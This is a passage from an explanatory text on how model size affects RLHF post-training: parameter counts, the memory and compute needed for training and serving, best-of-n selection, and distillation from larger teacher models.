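The figures in the table are the developers' own. Mistral (2025) gave the Large 3 figures when it announced the model, and Franzen (2026) reports the active parameter count for Large 4 in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The models went through different combinations of preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the table shows the sizes developers now tune but doesn't show which sizes suit RLHF alone.

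Large 4's total parameter count is far above the old range of 10 to 280 billion, but its active parameter count is well within that range and smaller than Sparrow's. A reported "model size" can therefore be misleading unless it is labeled as total or active parameters. Neither count alone reliably measures ability, because a mixture of experts can store more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters but doesn't apply everything it stores to each token.

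OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 but not that of GPT-4. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a closed model's advantage comes from its size. In blind comparisons of code reported by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4 to three open-weight rivals, but they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts. The difference could come from size, pretraining text, post-training or all three. Hugging Face guessed in 2022 that the companies' products used much larger models than their papers did.

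### Fitting the models in memory

A parameter commonly takes two bytes, so one copy of a 280-billion-parameter model needs about 560 gigabytes of memory. RLHF adds a frozen copy of the starting model, one or more reward models and often a value network. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and updates. Menick and colleagues spread GopherCite's networks across 128 machines. They also froze the first 48 of the policy's 80 layers and shared parameters between the policy and the value network.

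Training Sparrow required five models based on Chinchilla at the same time. Five separate copies would have taken about 700 gigabytes of memory. Glaese and colleagues instead kept the bottom 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers fixed and shared them among all five models, so each model needed its own version of only the top 16. If every layer is the same size, this takes 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the memory of one model, or about 252 gigabytes.

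Sharing layers lets a developer tune a larger model on the same hardware, but it limits what training can change. Hugging Face described the number of layers to freeze as an open research problem. When a developer reports a model size of 70 billion parameters, preference training may have adjusted all of them or only about a fifth.

A mixture of experts doesn't solve the memory problem. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may use different experts, so the system has to keep all one trillion parameters available. At two bytes each, they take 2 terabytes.

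### The cost of writing answers

Memory determines whether a developer can run a model at all, and the number of active parameters largely determines the cost of each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A dense model with 280 billion parameters therefore needs about 28 times as many operations per token as one with 10 billion. The table applies the same rule to several models and lists the memory needed for one copy of each at two bytes per parameter.

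| Model | Operations per token | Relative to dense 10 billion | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 0.6 | 238 GB |
| Dense, 10 billion | 2.0 × 10^10 | 1 | 20 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 9.8 × 10^10 | 4.9 | 2,000 GB |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^11 | 7 | 140 GB |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 5.6 × 10^11 | 28 | 560 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 | 40.5 | 810 GB |

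Large 4 needs less than a fifth of Gopher's operations per token, although it has more than three times as many parameters. Actual prices don't follow the ratios exactly, because the rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out the time spent moving parameters from memory to the processor, which can be the main delay when a model writes one token at a time.

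#### During reinforcement learning

A policy generates the answers it learns from, so its size affects how much compute every training round takes. Training a reasoning model on 50,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, requires generating 8 billion tokens. This takes about 1.9 petaflop/s-days for a dense 10-billion-parameter model, about 9 for Large 4, and about 52 for a dense 280-billion-parameter model. The last figure is nearly the 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used for all of the largest InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

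Training on the answers takes more compute than generating them. By the usual approximation, generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter, updating the policy takes another 6, and running the frozen copy takes 2, for a total of 10. A reward model as large as the policy adds 2 more, or 20%, while one that is 40 times smaller adds only 0.5%. A smaller reward model therefore saves a modest amount of compute unless the developer also uses a smaller value network, but it can save a lot of memory.

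#### After release

A developer trains a model with reinforcement learning once but pays to serve it for as long as people use it. Selecting the best of several answers adds to the serving cost. Generating Sparrow's eight candidates takes about as much computation as generating one answer with a 560-billion-parameter model, and the reward models must then score them. Glaese and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each reply.

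Nakano and colleagues looked for the combinations of model size and number of answers that gave the best results for a given amount of computation per question. They evaluated the 760-million-parameter model with 4 answers, the 13-billion one with 16 and the 175-billion one with 64. If the answers are equally long, writing 64 with the largest model takes about 54 times as much computation as writing 16 with the middle one. The largest system did best, and raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, but it might be too expensive for a product with many users. The main systems used supervised fine-tuning and selecting among several answers, because adding reinforcement learning brought no significant further benefit.

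Shorter answers also save money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing its parameters on October 29, 2026. According to Mistral, this additional reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41% and reduced the number of tokens it wrote by 30%. The model's size did not change, so a developer dissatisfied with a model's cost or ability can sometimes improve both with more post-training. This result covers only one size, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model would have gained as much.

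### Large models as teachers

A developer can also train a large model mainly to improve smaller ones. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, so the developer can run the large model to produce training data and then serve the small one. If Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter version wrote a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 9.4 petaflop/s-days of compute by the same rule. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on those examples would need about a fiftieth as many operations per token as the larger model.

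Many current recipes train on the outputs of other models. Lambert describes Tülu 3's million supervised examples as mostly synthetic, with answers from models that include GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. Alibaba used DeepSeek-style reinforcement learning only for its larger Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the larger ones' outputs. The best size for reinforcement learning in a model family may therefore be larger than the best size to deploy.

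A capable starting model can also reduce the need for human demonstrations. In GopherCite, Gopher could write its own first examples from a few demonstrations in a prompt, so people had the easier job of rating them. Nakano and colleagues, by contrast, collected about 6,000 human demonstrations for WebGPT because pretraining would not have taught a model the commands for their browser.

In distillation, the student is sometimes as large as the teacher. Some recipes train separate specialists and then combine them into one model. Lambert describes the specialists as branching off after a shared round of supervised fine-tuning, so they are normally the same size as the final model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each use more than ten specialists. The developer has to pay for reinforcement learning on each one, which makes a low number of active parameters more valuable.

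Distillation also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the sizes that developers report. If a small model performs well after post-training, some of its ability may come from a teacher many times its size. Its success is evidence that a small model can learn from a strong teacher's answers, but not that the same model would do well if it learned only from human demonstrations and preferences.
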